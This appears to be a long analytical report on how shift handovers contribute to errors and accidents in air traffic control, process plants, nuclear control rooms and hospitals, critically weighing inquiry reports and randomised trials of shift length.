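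A longer overlap would probably not have helped. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that outgoing controllers normally stayed for two minutes at most in light traffic. The supervisor gave the mistaken clearance three and a half minutes after the handover, and a colleague would have had nothing to notice before then.

Dorval airport in Montreal had a better rule. Controllers there did not normally hand over while an aircraft was waiting on the runway, and if they had to, the outgoing controller stayed until the aircraft was cleared for takeoff. The overlap therefore lasted until a task was finished rather than for a set number of minutes. In Ottawa, this rule would have kept the only person who knew about the jet from leaving the tower.

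Controllers were supposed to use a checklist, and both men later said that it would have made the incident less likely. But the copy for that position had been missing for some time, and neither the controllers nor their managers had noticed. Some staff thought the checklist was an overreaction to an earlier incident, and most thought that controllers should be free to choose their own reminders. That is reasonable while one person does the work, but a private reminder doesn't help the person who takes over. The Board recommended that every tower adopt a standard way to mark unfinished critical actions.

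### Melbourne, 2018

At Melbourne airport on 30 April 2018, the controller followed the handover procedure much more closely and still made an error. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes the incident in *Taxiing proximity event involving Airbus A321, VH-VWQ and Boeing 737, VH-VZB* (2019). The controller was responsible for aircraft taxiing on the ground. A trainee had been working the position under his supervision for nearly two hours when, at about 9:23, the controller took over to get the traffic in order for the next controller. It was the morning peak, and maintenance work had closed some taxiways. He later said that the trainee had not necessarily arranged the traffic as he would have.

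The outgoing controller told a Qantas Boeing 737 that was taxiing out to stop before taxiway A. At 9:27:43 he cleared a Jetstar Airbus, which had just landed, to taxi along taxiway A, giving it right of way where the two aircraft's routes crossed. Twenty seconds later he started the handover. He started the recording, switched on a loudspeaker so the incoming controller could hear the radio, and began reading the checklist. When he reached "Traffic", he said they would work through it as they went.

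At 9:28:39, less than a minute after clearing the Airbus, the controller cleared the 737 to continue along taxiway A. He had forgotten the earlier clearance and thought he had told the Airbus to stop before the junction. The Airbus captain saw the 737 approaching from his left, realised that its crew had not seen him, and braked hard. The controller also saw the conflict, but he was answering another aircraft, and the Airbus had already braked by the time he could tell it to give way. The 737's crew never noticed. The handover ended at 9:35, seven minutes after it began.

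The ATSB concluded that the workload during the handover probably contributed to the lapse. The controller had tried to wait for a quiet moment, but after five minutes of almost continuous radio calls he got a lull of only 30 seconds. The ATSB thought waiting for a longer lull might have reduced the risk. It had received reports of 13 earlier incidents since 2008 in which a handover played a part, and found the same extra work and divided attention in them. It is impossible to tell whether 13 is a lot without knowing how many handovers took place over those ten years.

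### Losing an item and dividing attention

In Ottawa, the outgoing controller knew about the jet but did not tell his replacement. A checklist, a marking that both men recognised, or a plugged-in headset could each have conveyed that information. In Melbourne, the controller was already using a checklist, but he forgot the information before passing it on, while he was still in charge of the traffic.

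Measures that help the incoming controller get all the information can distract the outgoing one. A longer briefing leaves out less, but it also distracts the outgoing controller from the aircraft for longer. The supervisor in Ottawa should have listened to the radio before taking over. In Melbourne the incoming controller could listen over a loudspeaker, but the outgoing controller said that the loudspeaker and being watched distracted him. The loudspeaker was also turned on 20 seconds too late for the incoming controller to hear the clearance that the outgoing controller then forgot. A second headset might have been better, since it lets the incoming controller listen without the noise.

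Written reminders help with both problems, because the outgoing controller has less to remember and the incoming controller can still read them. They have to be quick to write, though. Melbourne's electronic flight strips had a space for noting where an aircraft must stop, but the controller said people rarely used it because typing slowed them down when they were giving instructions in rapid succession.

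The two incidents would also count differently in statistics like Bailey's. The Ottawa error came three and a half minutes after the handover, so it would count as an error in the new controller's first ten minutes. The Melbourne error came before the new controller had accepted the position, so it would count against the outgoing controller, who was near the end of a two-hour spell. Measuring how often that kind of error happens would require counting errors in the last few minutes before controllers leave, but Bailey's tables record only how long controllers had been in position.

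## How have handovers contributed to accidents in plant control rooms?

Most of the evidence on handovers at oil platforms, refineries and fuel depots comes from official inquiries into accidents. These inquiries can trace how information that one person had but others never received contributed to an explosion hours later, but they cannot show how often information is lost without causing harm. Writers on plant handovers repeatedly cite the accidents at Piper Alpha, Texas City and Buncefield.

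### Piper Alpha, 1988

Explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), from CCPS, an American industry centre for process safety, summarises his findings.

Piper Alpha had two pumps for condensate, a liquid made up of light hydrocarbons such as propane. One ran while the other was on standby. Without them, the platform and two neighbouring ones would have had to shut down, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. On the day of the accident, the standby pump was out of service for maintenance. Maintenance staff had also removed its relief valve, which lets out excess pressure, and loosely fitted a metal plate over the open pipe.

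Each job had its own permit, a form that authorises maintenance work and warns operators that equipment is out of use. Staff had not put the valve back by the end of the shift, and decided to finish the job the next day rather than work overtime. The maintenance supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room, but did not tell the operators how far the job had got.

At the handover, the operators discussed the pump but not the valve, which neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned. The two permits did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different places. The incoming operators therefore knew only about the pump repair.

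Later in the shift the running pump failed, so the operators had the standby pump returned to service to keep up production. The metal plate was on the level above, where nobody at the pump could see it. The plate leaked, and the gas ignited. Cullen concluded that as little as 30 kg of condensate had probably escaped over about thirty seconds, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*.

Part of this failure happened before the shift handover. If the maintenance supervisor told no operator about the valve, the outgoing operators may not have known about it. A longer conversation between the two shifts would then have helped only if they had also gone through the suspended permits together. The Press and Journal reports that Cullen criticised both the handover and the permit system.

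Problems with both permits and handovers were familiar on the platform. Supervisors often left permits on the control room desk instead of returning them in person, and operators often signed off jobs without inspecting them. One staff member said of the handovers and logs, "It was a surprise when you found out some things which were going on." According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), managers heard of no problems with the permits and assumed that all was well.

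The missing message explains why the operators started the pump, but it took other failures to turn a small leak into a disaster. The fire pumps were on manual control because divers were in the water, and after the explosion nobody could reach them. About half of the sprinkler heads in the worst-affected area were blocked and would have failed even with water. Neighbouring platforms kept their pipelines running for 30 to 60 minutes. Fire then burst the large gas pipelines, which had no fire protection. In the living quarters, 81 people died of smoke inhalation while they waited for instructions.

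### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives an unusually detailed account of the shift change that morning.

Operators were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. The unit's 170-foot tower separated raffinate, a mixture of hydrocarbons, into a light and a heavy liquid. At about 2:15 a.m., the night lead operator began to fill the tower from a small control room near the unit. He stopped when the level gauge read 99%, but the gauge covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower, and the liquid had reached 13 feet. One high-level alarm sounded. A separate alarm should have sounded, but it was faulty, and nobody noticed.

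The night lead operator had filled the pipes and heat exchangers as well as the tower. He did not use the start-up procedure, which had a space to initial each completed step. He went home shortly before five, about an hour early, after briefly telling his supervisor and the night board operator what he had done. The board operator had spent the night running two other units from the central control room.

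The entry in the central log read, "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." In refinery jargon, to pack equipment means to fill it. The CSB quotes the entry elsewhere in its report as "Packed raff with raff". Neither version records how much liquid went in, which equipment contained it or what the next shift should do.

The day board operator arrived at 6:06 and the night board operator left at 6:23, so they had at most 17 minutes together. They talked, but the night board operator had not filled the tower and could add little to the log. The day board operator took the log entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid. The day supervisor with experience of the unit arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

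The day board operator's mistake about the pipes mattered because, in his experience, the level in the tower dropped when the pumps started and liquid filled the connected equipment. This time the equipment was already full. If the level dropped too far, the furnace that heated the liquid could shut down, so he had a reason to begin with a high level and to accept a gauge that showed it falling.

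A second misunderstanding, this time within the day shift, kept the tower's outlet closed. The day lead operator believed he had said that the light liquid should not go to its usual tank. The board operator understood that the heavy liquid, which left from the bottom of the tower, should not go to storage. He restarted the flow into the tower at 9:51 with the outlet valve shut, and for about three hours almost nothing came out. As the tower filled, its faulty gauge showed the level going down:

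| Time | Gauge reading | Height this implied | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| After filling by the night shift | 99% | 9.0 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower and forced open the relief valves. The valves discharged into a drum with a stack that was open to the air. Fuel shot out of the stack, and the vapour exploded six minutes later. All the people who died were contractors in or near trailers that BP had placed too close to the unit.

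The CSB lists the poor handover among the reasons for the overfilling, but it is unclear how much a good one would have helped. The night shift had filled only 13 feet of the 170-foot tower. The day board operator saw a reading of 97% and thought it normal, with some justification, because the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in 15 of the previous 19 start-ups. He also expected the level to fall as the tower heated up, regardless of what was in the pipes.

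A thorough briefing would have corrected his belief about the pipes, and a completed procedure would have shown him which steps remained. But the gauge would still have given a false reading, and the instruction about the outlet would still have been misheard. He was also running three units alone, after 29 consecutive days of twelve-hour shifts, and the experienced supervisor left at 10:47 for a family emergency. The handover probably made the disaster more likely, but it was much less decisive than the one at Piper Alpha.

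BP had no rule on what operators at Texas City should communicate at a shift change. Its training document advised that each shift must clearly understand what earlier shifts had done, but managers did not enforce this. BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had already studied its handovers and written a policy to improve them, but Texas City did not adopt the lessons.

Companies' failure to learn from accidents is also a theme of CSB's digest for the twentieth anniversary of the explosion. The digest repeats a lesson from CSB's report on a more recent fatal fire, at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo: companies need systems to stop known failures, such as overflowing vessels, from happening again. This lesson is about keeping knowledge within a company over years rather than passing it from one shift to the next, but in both cases knowledge is lost when the people who have it leave.

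### Buncefield, 2005

Buncefield was a large fuel depot in Hertfordshire, north of London. Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across, which exploded. More than 40 people were injured but nobody died, and the fire lasted five days. The main official account of the underlying causes is *Buncefield*, published by HSE and the Environment Agency, which together regulate major hazards in England as the COMAH Competent Authority.

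Three pipelines supplied the site. The control room supervisors operated one of them, the Finaline. Staff elsewhere controlled the other two, and the supervisors had no direct display of whether fuel was flowing through them or how fast. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline to Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

The handover log had the same gap, with a section for the Finaline only, so supervisors recorded the other two pipelines as they saw fit, if at all. It also covered only the state of the site at the end of the shift, not what had happened during it. The supervisors met face to face and tried to allow 15 minutes, unpaid, but Wilkinson and Lardner put the usual length at about ten. When time was short, supervisors told each other things instead of writing them down.

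Wilkinson, who worked on the official investigation, and Lardner trace the confusion back through several shifts. The last four handovers before the accident took place while the pipelines were busy. One involved a supervisor who had been working independently for only six weeks. On the Saturday, a single day supervisor covered both the pipelines and the rest of the terminal, and so had to hand over two jobs.

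By that night, large batches of unleaded petrol were arriving through two pipelines at once, and the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. What each person knew or said is less clear than at Texas City. In 2012 Wilkinson and Lardner asked HSE to publish a fuller account of the events leading up to the overflow.

At 3:05 a.m. the gauge in Tank 912 stuck, so the level on the screen stopped rising while petrol kept flowing in. The supervisors relied on alarms to know when a tank was nearly full, but these alarms used the same gauge and could not sound. The screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. A supervisor who was unsure which tank was filling would also have had less reason to question a level that had stopped rising.

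Petrol began to overflow at 5:37. An independent switch should have closed the pipelines before then. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the contractor who installed it thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and had not fitted one.

The shift system also hid a warning about the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor. They did not record these failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. Somebody who had dealt with all 14 would surely have stopped trusting the gauge, but because the failures were spread across shifts, each supervisor could treat a stuck gauge as a small fault that he had fixed.

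The two accounts give the handovers different weight. The Competent Authority names the gauge and the switch as the immediate causes and discusses handover later in its report, but not in the executive summary. Wilkinson and Lardner say that handover failures contributed significantly. Both can be right, because a working switch would have stopped the overflow whatever the supervisors believed, but they might have noticed the problem without it if they had understood the situation correctly. Even then, they had no shutdown control of their own for that pipeline, so somebody would have had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

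In 1983, staff at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, accidentally released highly radioactive liquid into the sea. HSE attributes the release to a failure of communication between shifts. In *Shift Handover – Where are we now?*, Jim Ross, a consultant at a company that sells electronic log software, says the failure left staff confused about the contents of a tank that they pumped out to sea.

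### What plants are advised to do

HSE's guidance addresses most of these failures. It advises staff to hand over face to face, using both speech and writing, and to treat the handover as a joint responsibility. It also advises managers to allow enough time for the handover and to design the log around what the incoming shift needs to know. At Buncefield, such a log would have had a section for each pipeline that could fill a tank, including those the supervisors did not control.

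HSE also asks companies to identify the riskier handovers in advance. Wilkinson and Lardner list five kinds:

- after a long absence, such as a crew's return to an offshore platform
- between experienced and inexperienced staff
- during a plant upset
- when maintenance continues from one shift to the next
- when a safety system is overridden or out of action.

At Piper Alpha, maintenance continued across the shift change and a safety valve was missing. At Buncefield, an inexperienced supervisor took part in the handover, and nobody on the site knew that the independent switch did not work. Handovers during a start-up, such as the one at Texas City, need as much care as those during an upset. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, analysed 15 years of its operations and found that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as during normal running. CCPS puts the figure at five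 times.

Meeting face to face is not enough by itself. The supervisors at Buncefield met, and so did the two board operators at Texas City, but neither operator had filled the tower. The person who did the work needs to meet the person who will continue it. If the first person has to leave early, a second-hand account is a poor substitute, and the start-up might have to wait until somebody has checked the equipment.

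Wilkinson and Lardner say that a handover on a twelve-hour rota typically takes up to 30 minutes, though a simple, well-organised one can be shorter, and that the company should pay for any extra time. They suggest that the two operators go through the display screens together so that neither relies on a mistaken assumption. At Buncefield, this would have brought each tank's window to the front at least twice a day.

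Offshore crews need more help at handover because they come back after two or three weeks away. Wilkinson and Lardner suggest giving returning crews a file of what has happened in their absence. The person going home is also likely to be at their most tired, and transport changes can cut the handover short. The two consultants had heard of crews who relied on a quick conversation in the heliport lounge.

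British nuclear sites that Wilkinson and Lardner visited had better handover arrangements than most. After the individual handovers, key staff from both shifts stood around the control desks for about 15 minutes while the incoming manager led them through current problems, continuing work and expected events. This gave staff in other jobs a chance to mention a problem such as a missing valve. But the sites did not identify which of their handovers were riskier.

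Patterson and colleagues drew up a list of 21 handover strategies from their visits to mission control, nuclear plants and dispatch centres. Wilkinson and Lardner found that the list differed little from other published advice. Observing careful organisations shows what they do, but it cannot show which of their habits prevent accidents. For example, those workplaces did not use read-back, although Wilkinson and Lardner recommend that staff confirm key information.

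The agreement between different industries' guides is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them are not independent. They go back to the same work by Lardner, who studied handovers at a safety-critical plant for a master's thesis in 1992 and later turned it into a literature review for HSE. NASA's advice for its Mars rover team, the British guide for aircraft maintenance and much of the writing on patient safety all draw on this work.

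*Shift Handover After Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013) concludes that industry needs to apply the existing guidance rather than do more research. Companies have been slow to apply it. HSE had published advice on handovers since 1989, well before the accidents at Texas City and Buncefield. When HSE examined 16 offshore companies, it found unclear responsibilities, little or no training and few checks on handovers, according to EHS Today's *Why Poor Shift Handover Can Lead to Serious Oil & Gas Incidents* (2019).

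But the need for research is greater than they suggest. Their case rests on accidents and expert judgement, neither of which can show how many accidents the guidance prevents. In the hospital studies of I-PASS, handovers improved greatly at some sites without any clear fall in errors. Better handovers could likewise fail to reduce accidents at a plant where the real weakness is a broken gauge.

### An experiment with refinery logs

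One part of the guidance, the structured log, has at least been tested in an experiment. For *Effective Shift Handover*, Plocher, Yin and colleagues recruited ten pairs of operators at the Engen refinery in Durban, South Africa. On a simulator, one operator in each pair dealt with a power failure or a burst steam line, shut down the unit and handed over to the other, who had to start it up again. They then swapped roles and worked through the other emergency.

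In the first trial, the operators used the refinery's normal log, which had broad headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment". In the second, they used a log that broke these headings down into a detailed checklist, and they had to state when there was nothing to report. They could record the same information in either log.

| Measure | Normal log | Checklist log |
|---|---|---|
| Expected items written in the log | 57% | 76% |
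| Items the incoming operator recalled | 42% | 51% |
| Questions answered correctly during the shift | 49% | 56% |
| Length of handover | 280 seconds | 324 seconds |

The checklist clearly improved the log. Incoming operators' recall and understanding improved less, and with only ten pairs, those gains could be due to chance. Even with the better log, incoming operators recalled only about half of the items. They could consult a printed copy, so poor recall matters less than it would after a conversation alone, but an operator who has forgotten an item may not think to look it up.

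The order of the trials may have exaggerated the benefit. Every pair used the normal log first, because Plocher and colleagues were concerned that operators who had seen the checklist might carry its headings over to the normal log. But by the second trial, the operators had practised on the simulator and learned what sort of questions to expect. A better design would have used separate groups of operators for the two logs.

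Most of the researchers worked for Honeywell, which makes the log software used in the experiment and led the consortium that paid for the experiment. The researchers make the plausible but untested suggestion that beginners might benefit more, because these operators had a median of 20 years' experience and already knew what to pass on.

### What accident reports can and cannot show

The largest gap in the evidence is the number of similar handovers that did not lead to an accident. A site with two shift changes a day has about 730 handovers a year. Wilkinson and Lardner say that the supervisors at Buncefield were following normal practice, so the depot must have had hundreds of equally informal handovers before the one that preceded the explosion. Bad handovers may be well worth preventing even if only one in several thousand leads to disaster, but nobody can calculate that risk from the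 disasters alone.

At Texas City, the CSB found from five years of computer records that operators routinely overfilled the tower during start-ups. A spoken handover leaves no such record, so investigators cannot tell whether the handover on the morning of the explosion was unusually poor or typical.

Hindsight makes the missing message look more obvious than it was. Ross describes a study of an offshore platform in which a researcher collected a week's pages from log books and handover reports. The pages weighed 3.5 kilograms and recorded 120 different routine tasks, as well as equipment failures, small leaks and temporary repairs. Before an explosion, the relief valve that everyone later recognises as important would have been one of many unfinished jobs, and an operator could have read about it and forgotten it within four hours.

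An inquiry may also have to work from incomplete evidence. Little physical evidence remained of Piper Alpha, and none of its senior managers survived, so Cullen could only identify the most likely of several explanations. At Texas City, the day board operator described how he had interpreted the log after an explosion had killed 15 people. His account fits the evidence but depends on his memory of that morning.

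Companies may also undercount communication failures. Ross argues that this is probable because investigators seldom examine such failures closely. His employer would benefit if companies took the problem more seriously, but the argument is reasonable, since it is easier to inspect a broken valve than to establish what two people said. However, a box marked "briefing" can lead investigators to blame the handover too readily, as the air traffic reports showed.

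One way to estimate how much handover contributed to each accident is to ask what would have happened if the incoming shift had known everything the outgoing shift and its colleagues knew, though the answers are uncertain. At Piper Alpha, the operators would almost certainly have left the pump alone. At Texas City, the board operator would have known that the pipes were full but might still have trusted the gauge. At Buncefield, the supervisors would have known that the gauge often stuck and which pipeline supplied the tank, so they would have had a fair chance of stopping the overflow.

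### Two figures from the trade press

Articles that promote better handovers sometimes make much bolder statistical claims. EHS Today states that start-ups, shutdowns and changeovers take up less than 5% of staff time but account for 40% of plant incidents, which it attributes to research by an unnamed oil and gas company. It also claims, without naming a source, that half of incidents in the process industry are related to communication errors during shift handovers.

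The 40% figure is believable, but it is weak evidence about handovers. It implies that an incident is at least 12 times as likely in an hour of these periods as in an hour of normal running. Amoco found a tenfold difference for start-ups, so start-ups and shutdowns could account for most of the increase. "Changeover" may not even mean a change of shift, since plants also use the word for switching from one product to another. If it does, two half-hour handovers a day would take up about 4% of the time, leaving little of the 5% for start-ups and shutdowns.

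The claim about every second incident does not follow from the 40%, although EHS Today presents it as if it did. The 40% is based on when incidents happened, which does not show what caused them. A bad handover may cause an accident many hours later, as at Texas City, and an accident during a handover may have nothing to do with what anyone said. Half would also be a remarkably high share, since even the tick-box reports from air traffic control, which probably exaggerated the problem, linked only 23% of errors to briefings. A company should not use either figure to estimate what better handovers would save without knowing which incidents were counted and how their causes were decided.

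A company could collect better figures from its own logs. In the week of log pages from the offshore platform, the researcher found 15 minor incidents and several human errors, such as a valve closed by mistake and a part left out during reassembly. Staff rarely reported such events formally. If a company counted them over a year and noted which jobs had passed from one shift to another, it could compare the error rate for those jobs with the rate for similar jobs completed within one shift. The platform's logs often left out why something went wrong, so the company would also have to ask the people involved while they still remembered.

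## When is it better to change people than to keep the same person on?

Keeping one person on a job avoids a handover, but a replacement is rested and may notice a fixation error that the first person can no longer see.

### The open valve at Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, water pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and one of its two reactors shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it was meant to, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

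Over the next 100 minutes, more than a third of the cooling water escaped. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. Because the water level in the tank was high, the operators did not suspect a leak. They had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it.

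Brian Mehler, a supervisor who was due to work the day shift at the other reactor, arrived about two hours into the accident. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler* (1979), he says he saw that the pressure was low although the pressuriser was full. He concluded that there was steam in the pipes leading from the reactor and either the pressuriser's heaters had failed or a valve was open. A colleague checked the heaters' circuit breakers and found nothing wrong.

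Mehler also checked the temperatures in the discharge pipes of three valves. The relief valve's pipe was about 26 degrees hotter than the other two, which suggested to him that the valve was leaking slightly. He told the foreman to close the block valve, a backup on the same line, and the pressure began to recover.

The crew then told Mehler that they had already looked at those temperatures and seen no difference. The night supervisor also had an explanation for a hot pipe, which was that the valves often leaked a little in normal running and a pipe took time to cool after its valve had opened. Mehler had the same instruments as the crew and knew less about the previous two hours, but he had not spent those hours getting used to the readings.

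Mehler may not deserve all the credit. One of the operators testified that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing the valve, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. Around the same time, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked about the block valve by telephone. Mehler gave his interview seven weeks later, when everyone knew which valve had stuck.

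Other newcomers had already missed the leak. The head of technical support arrived at about 4:45, found readings unlike any he had seen, and did not work out the cause. Mehler corrected only part of the crew's mistake. He did not check how much water the emergency pumps were supplying, and nobody turned them back up for almost an hour after the valve was closed. By 6:48 as much as two thirds of the reactor core was out of the water.

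A fixation error can also end without a newcomer. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes an incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open as in the later accident at Three Mile Island. The shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, was as puzzled as his crew. About 23 minutes in, he heard that the pressure was rising in the building around the reactor, realised that steam must be escaping, and shouted for someone to close the block valve. The pressure in the building also rose at Three Mile Island, but the operators there turned on the cooling fans without asking where the heat was coming from.

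The plant's normal procedure was to call in a second supervisor after a shutdown, so Mehler joined the night crew without replacing anyone. This gave the plant a new observer without losing what the crew knew. Sending the crew home at six might have been much riskier, since a whole new team would have had to learn the state of a damaged reactor from people who had misunderstood it.

### Relief anaesthetists who find errors and cause them

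The best early evidence on how often newcomers help comes from a 1982 study by Cooper and colleagues, who collected more than 1,000 critical incidents in anaesthesia, such as a syringe mix-up or a disconnected breathing tube. Agarwala and Lane-Fall (2017), in *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs*, report that 96 of these incidents were associated with one anaesthetist relieving another. The relief anaesthetist discovered an error or other lapse in care in 28 of them and helped cause the incident in 10. The other 58 fell into neither group.

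A relief anaesthetist may notice that the patient's blood pressure has been drifting down or that the vaporiser, which supplies the anaesthetic gas, is empty. Slow changes like these are hard to see for someone who has watched every step. But relief can also lead to errors. In one case, a trainee covering for a consultant's break changed a syringe of propofol, the drug keeping the patient asleep, and forgot to restart the pump, which nobody noticed until the patient moved.

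The ratio of nearly three to one probably overstates the benefit of relief. A newcomer who finds an empty vaporiser recognises the error at once and remembers it. If the outgoing anaesthetist forgets to mention an allergy, any harm may appear hours later, and nobody may connect it with the relief. Some of the 28 errors would also have been found without relief. The balance seems to depend on the hospital too, because early results from a second one showed relief causing as many incidents as it uncovered. Cooper concluded in 1989 that relief was probably better than no relief, but that unsafe relief was probably worse than none.

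Terekhov and colleagues, whose large study found no clear link between handovers and harm, also found that patients did slightly better when their anaesthetists took short breaks. The table in Zou and colleagues gives an odds ratio of 0.933 (0.890 to 0.977) for death in hospital or a major complication. If 10 in 100 patients had such an outcome without breaks, about 9.4 in 100 would have one with breaks. The odds ratio was 0.855 (0.760 to 0.962) for a different list of complications, counted up to 30 days after surgery.

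Agarwala and Lane-Fall suggest that the person giving the break may bring experience and fresh eyes, but that a department able to give breaks may just have enough staff to help in a crisis. Anaesthetists may also be more willing to leave the room when a patient is stable, and hospital records don't show how smoothly an operation was going. Such differences could easily produce an effect this small.

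If breaks do help, it may be because they disrupt continuity much less than a complete handover does. An anaesthetist who returns after fifteen minutes is rested and still remembers the first half of the operation, whereas after a handover there may be nobody in the room who does.

### Longer shifts or more handovers

Several randomised trials of longer and shorter shifts for trainee doctors provide the most direct test of whether tiredness or handovers do more harm.

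*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. On the traditional schedule, three interns took turns staying overnight. They were scheduled to work about 80 hours a week, with up to 34 hours at a stretch. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work. One covered the day until 10 p.m. and another arrived at 9 p.m., which gave them an hour to hand over under a senior resident's supervision. No shift was meant to last much more than 16 hours.

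Physicians observed the interns day and night for 5,888 hours. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one, a fall of 26%. Serious diagnostic errors fell from 18.6 to 3.3. On the new schedule, the interns slept nearly an hour more each day and had fewer lapses of attention. The observers knew which schedule the interns were on, but the two physicians who judged each error did not.

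The trial could not show whether fewer patients came to harm. Preventable adverse events did not differ significantly, but the researchers had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% drop in events that involved interns. The new schedule also included a supervised overlap and an extra intern, so the trial is better evidence for shorter shifts with good handovers than for shorter shifts alone.

Much larger trials then found no difference in patients' outcomes. FIRST assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to either the standard limits on residents' hours or more flexible rules. HealthDay's *Flexible Duty Hour Policies Don't Harm Patient Outcomes* (2016) reports that outcomes among 138,691 patients were no worse under the flexible rules. Henry's *Findings on flexible duty hours for medical residents* reports that the flexible hours improved continuity of care but had some personal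 drawbacks for the residents.

The iCOMPARE trial randomly assigned internal medicine programmes to allow or forbid long shifts. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) report that death rates did not change, though they think the trial was too small to settle the question. They also point out that most first-year surgical residents spend little time in the operating theatre, so their tiredness may have had little effect on the deaths and surgical complications counted in the FIRST trial. After FIRST, the American body that accredits training programmes dropped its 16-hour limit for first-year doctors and allowed shifts of 24 to 28 hours again.

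Soon's *Why Do the Doctor Duty-Hour Trials Disagree?* (2026) attributes the disagreement to what each trial measured. This is a plausible partial explanation, because errors are much more common than deaths, and nurses and senior doctors catch many of them before they hurt anyone. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a later trial counted errors in much the same way as the Boston one and got the opposite result.

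### Why ROSTERS found more errors

That trial was ROSTERS, which Landrigan and several of his Boston colleagues ran in six US children's intensive care units from 2013 to 2017. It compared a schedule that included shifts of 24 hours or more with one that rotated residents through day and night shifts of 16 hours or less. Each unit used one schedule for a year and the other for the next, in random order. The trial left out the first four months of each year to let staff adjust.

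| | Long shifts | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours slept per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Days with under four hours' sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors by residents, per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors by all staff, per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

After adjustment for unit and period, residents on the shorter shifts made 53% more serious errors (relative risk 1.53, interval 1.37 to 1.72), although the researchers had expected fewer. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because these residents slept more and did better on alertness tests.

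The evidence counts against more frequent handovers as the main cause of the rise in errors, though it does not rule them out. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* puts the increase in handovers at about 25%. Handovers became more frequent in all six units, but errors rose in only three, stayed about level in two and fell by three quarters in one. The Boston trial had also added handovers, and errors there fell. Extra handovers might do harm only in units that handle them badly, but Landrigan and colleagues compared the six units' handover methods and found no obvious pattern of that kind.

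The ROSTERS researchers think workload is a more likely explanation for the errors. The Boston hospital had added a fourth intern to keep the number of patients per intern steady. The ROSTERS units made their own staffing plans, and the number of patients per resident rose by almost a third. Errors increased in the three units where residents already had the most patients and decreased in the unit where they had the fewest.

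The statistical support for this explanation is weak. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the relative risk fell from 1.53 to 0.54, which would mean that shorter shifts nearly halved errors. But when they sorted the same workloads into groups, the relative risk was 0.74 with four groups and 1.32 with three. The adjusted result is unreliable because its direction depends on the number of groups. With only six units, it is also hard to separate the effect of workload from everything else that differed between them.

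The recorded error rate among other staff was 60% higher during the shorter shifts than during the long ones, although the trial set out to change only the residents' schedules. Subtracting the residents' errors from the total gives about 84 errors per 1,000 patient-days during the shorter shifts and 53 during the long ones. Overstretched residents may have left nurses and senior doctors with more to do and fewer people to check their work. Or the data collectors' knowledge of the schedule may have affected how many errors they recorded.

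ROSTERS therefore suggests that a hospital can lose the benefit of rested doctors if it shortens their shifts without hiring more. It is poor evidence that long shifts are safer in themselves. Workload and handovers may also make each other worse, because a resident with nine patients has more to pass on each evening than one with six.

Shorter shifts do not always make doctors less tired. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a systematic review, describes one randomised trial in which residents on shorter shifts were less sleepy and had fewer lapses of attention, and several others in which they were no less sleepy or tired. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a French guideline on staffing intensive care units, cites a trial by Parshuram and colleagues in which adverse events and continuity of care did not differ between 12-, 16- and 24-hour schedules.

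### The supervisor in the Washington tower

Attention can fade within a couple of hours, even in someone who has slept well. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The tower's operations supervisor had been supervising for over two hours and had worked at various positions for over four. When the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) met on 27 January 2026 to consider its findings, Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that this time on duty had probably made the supervisor less alert and less able to judge the risks.

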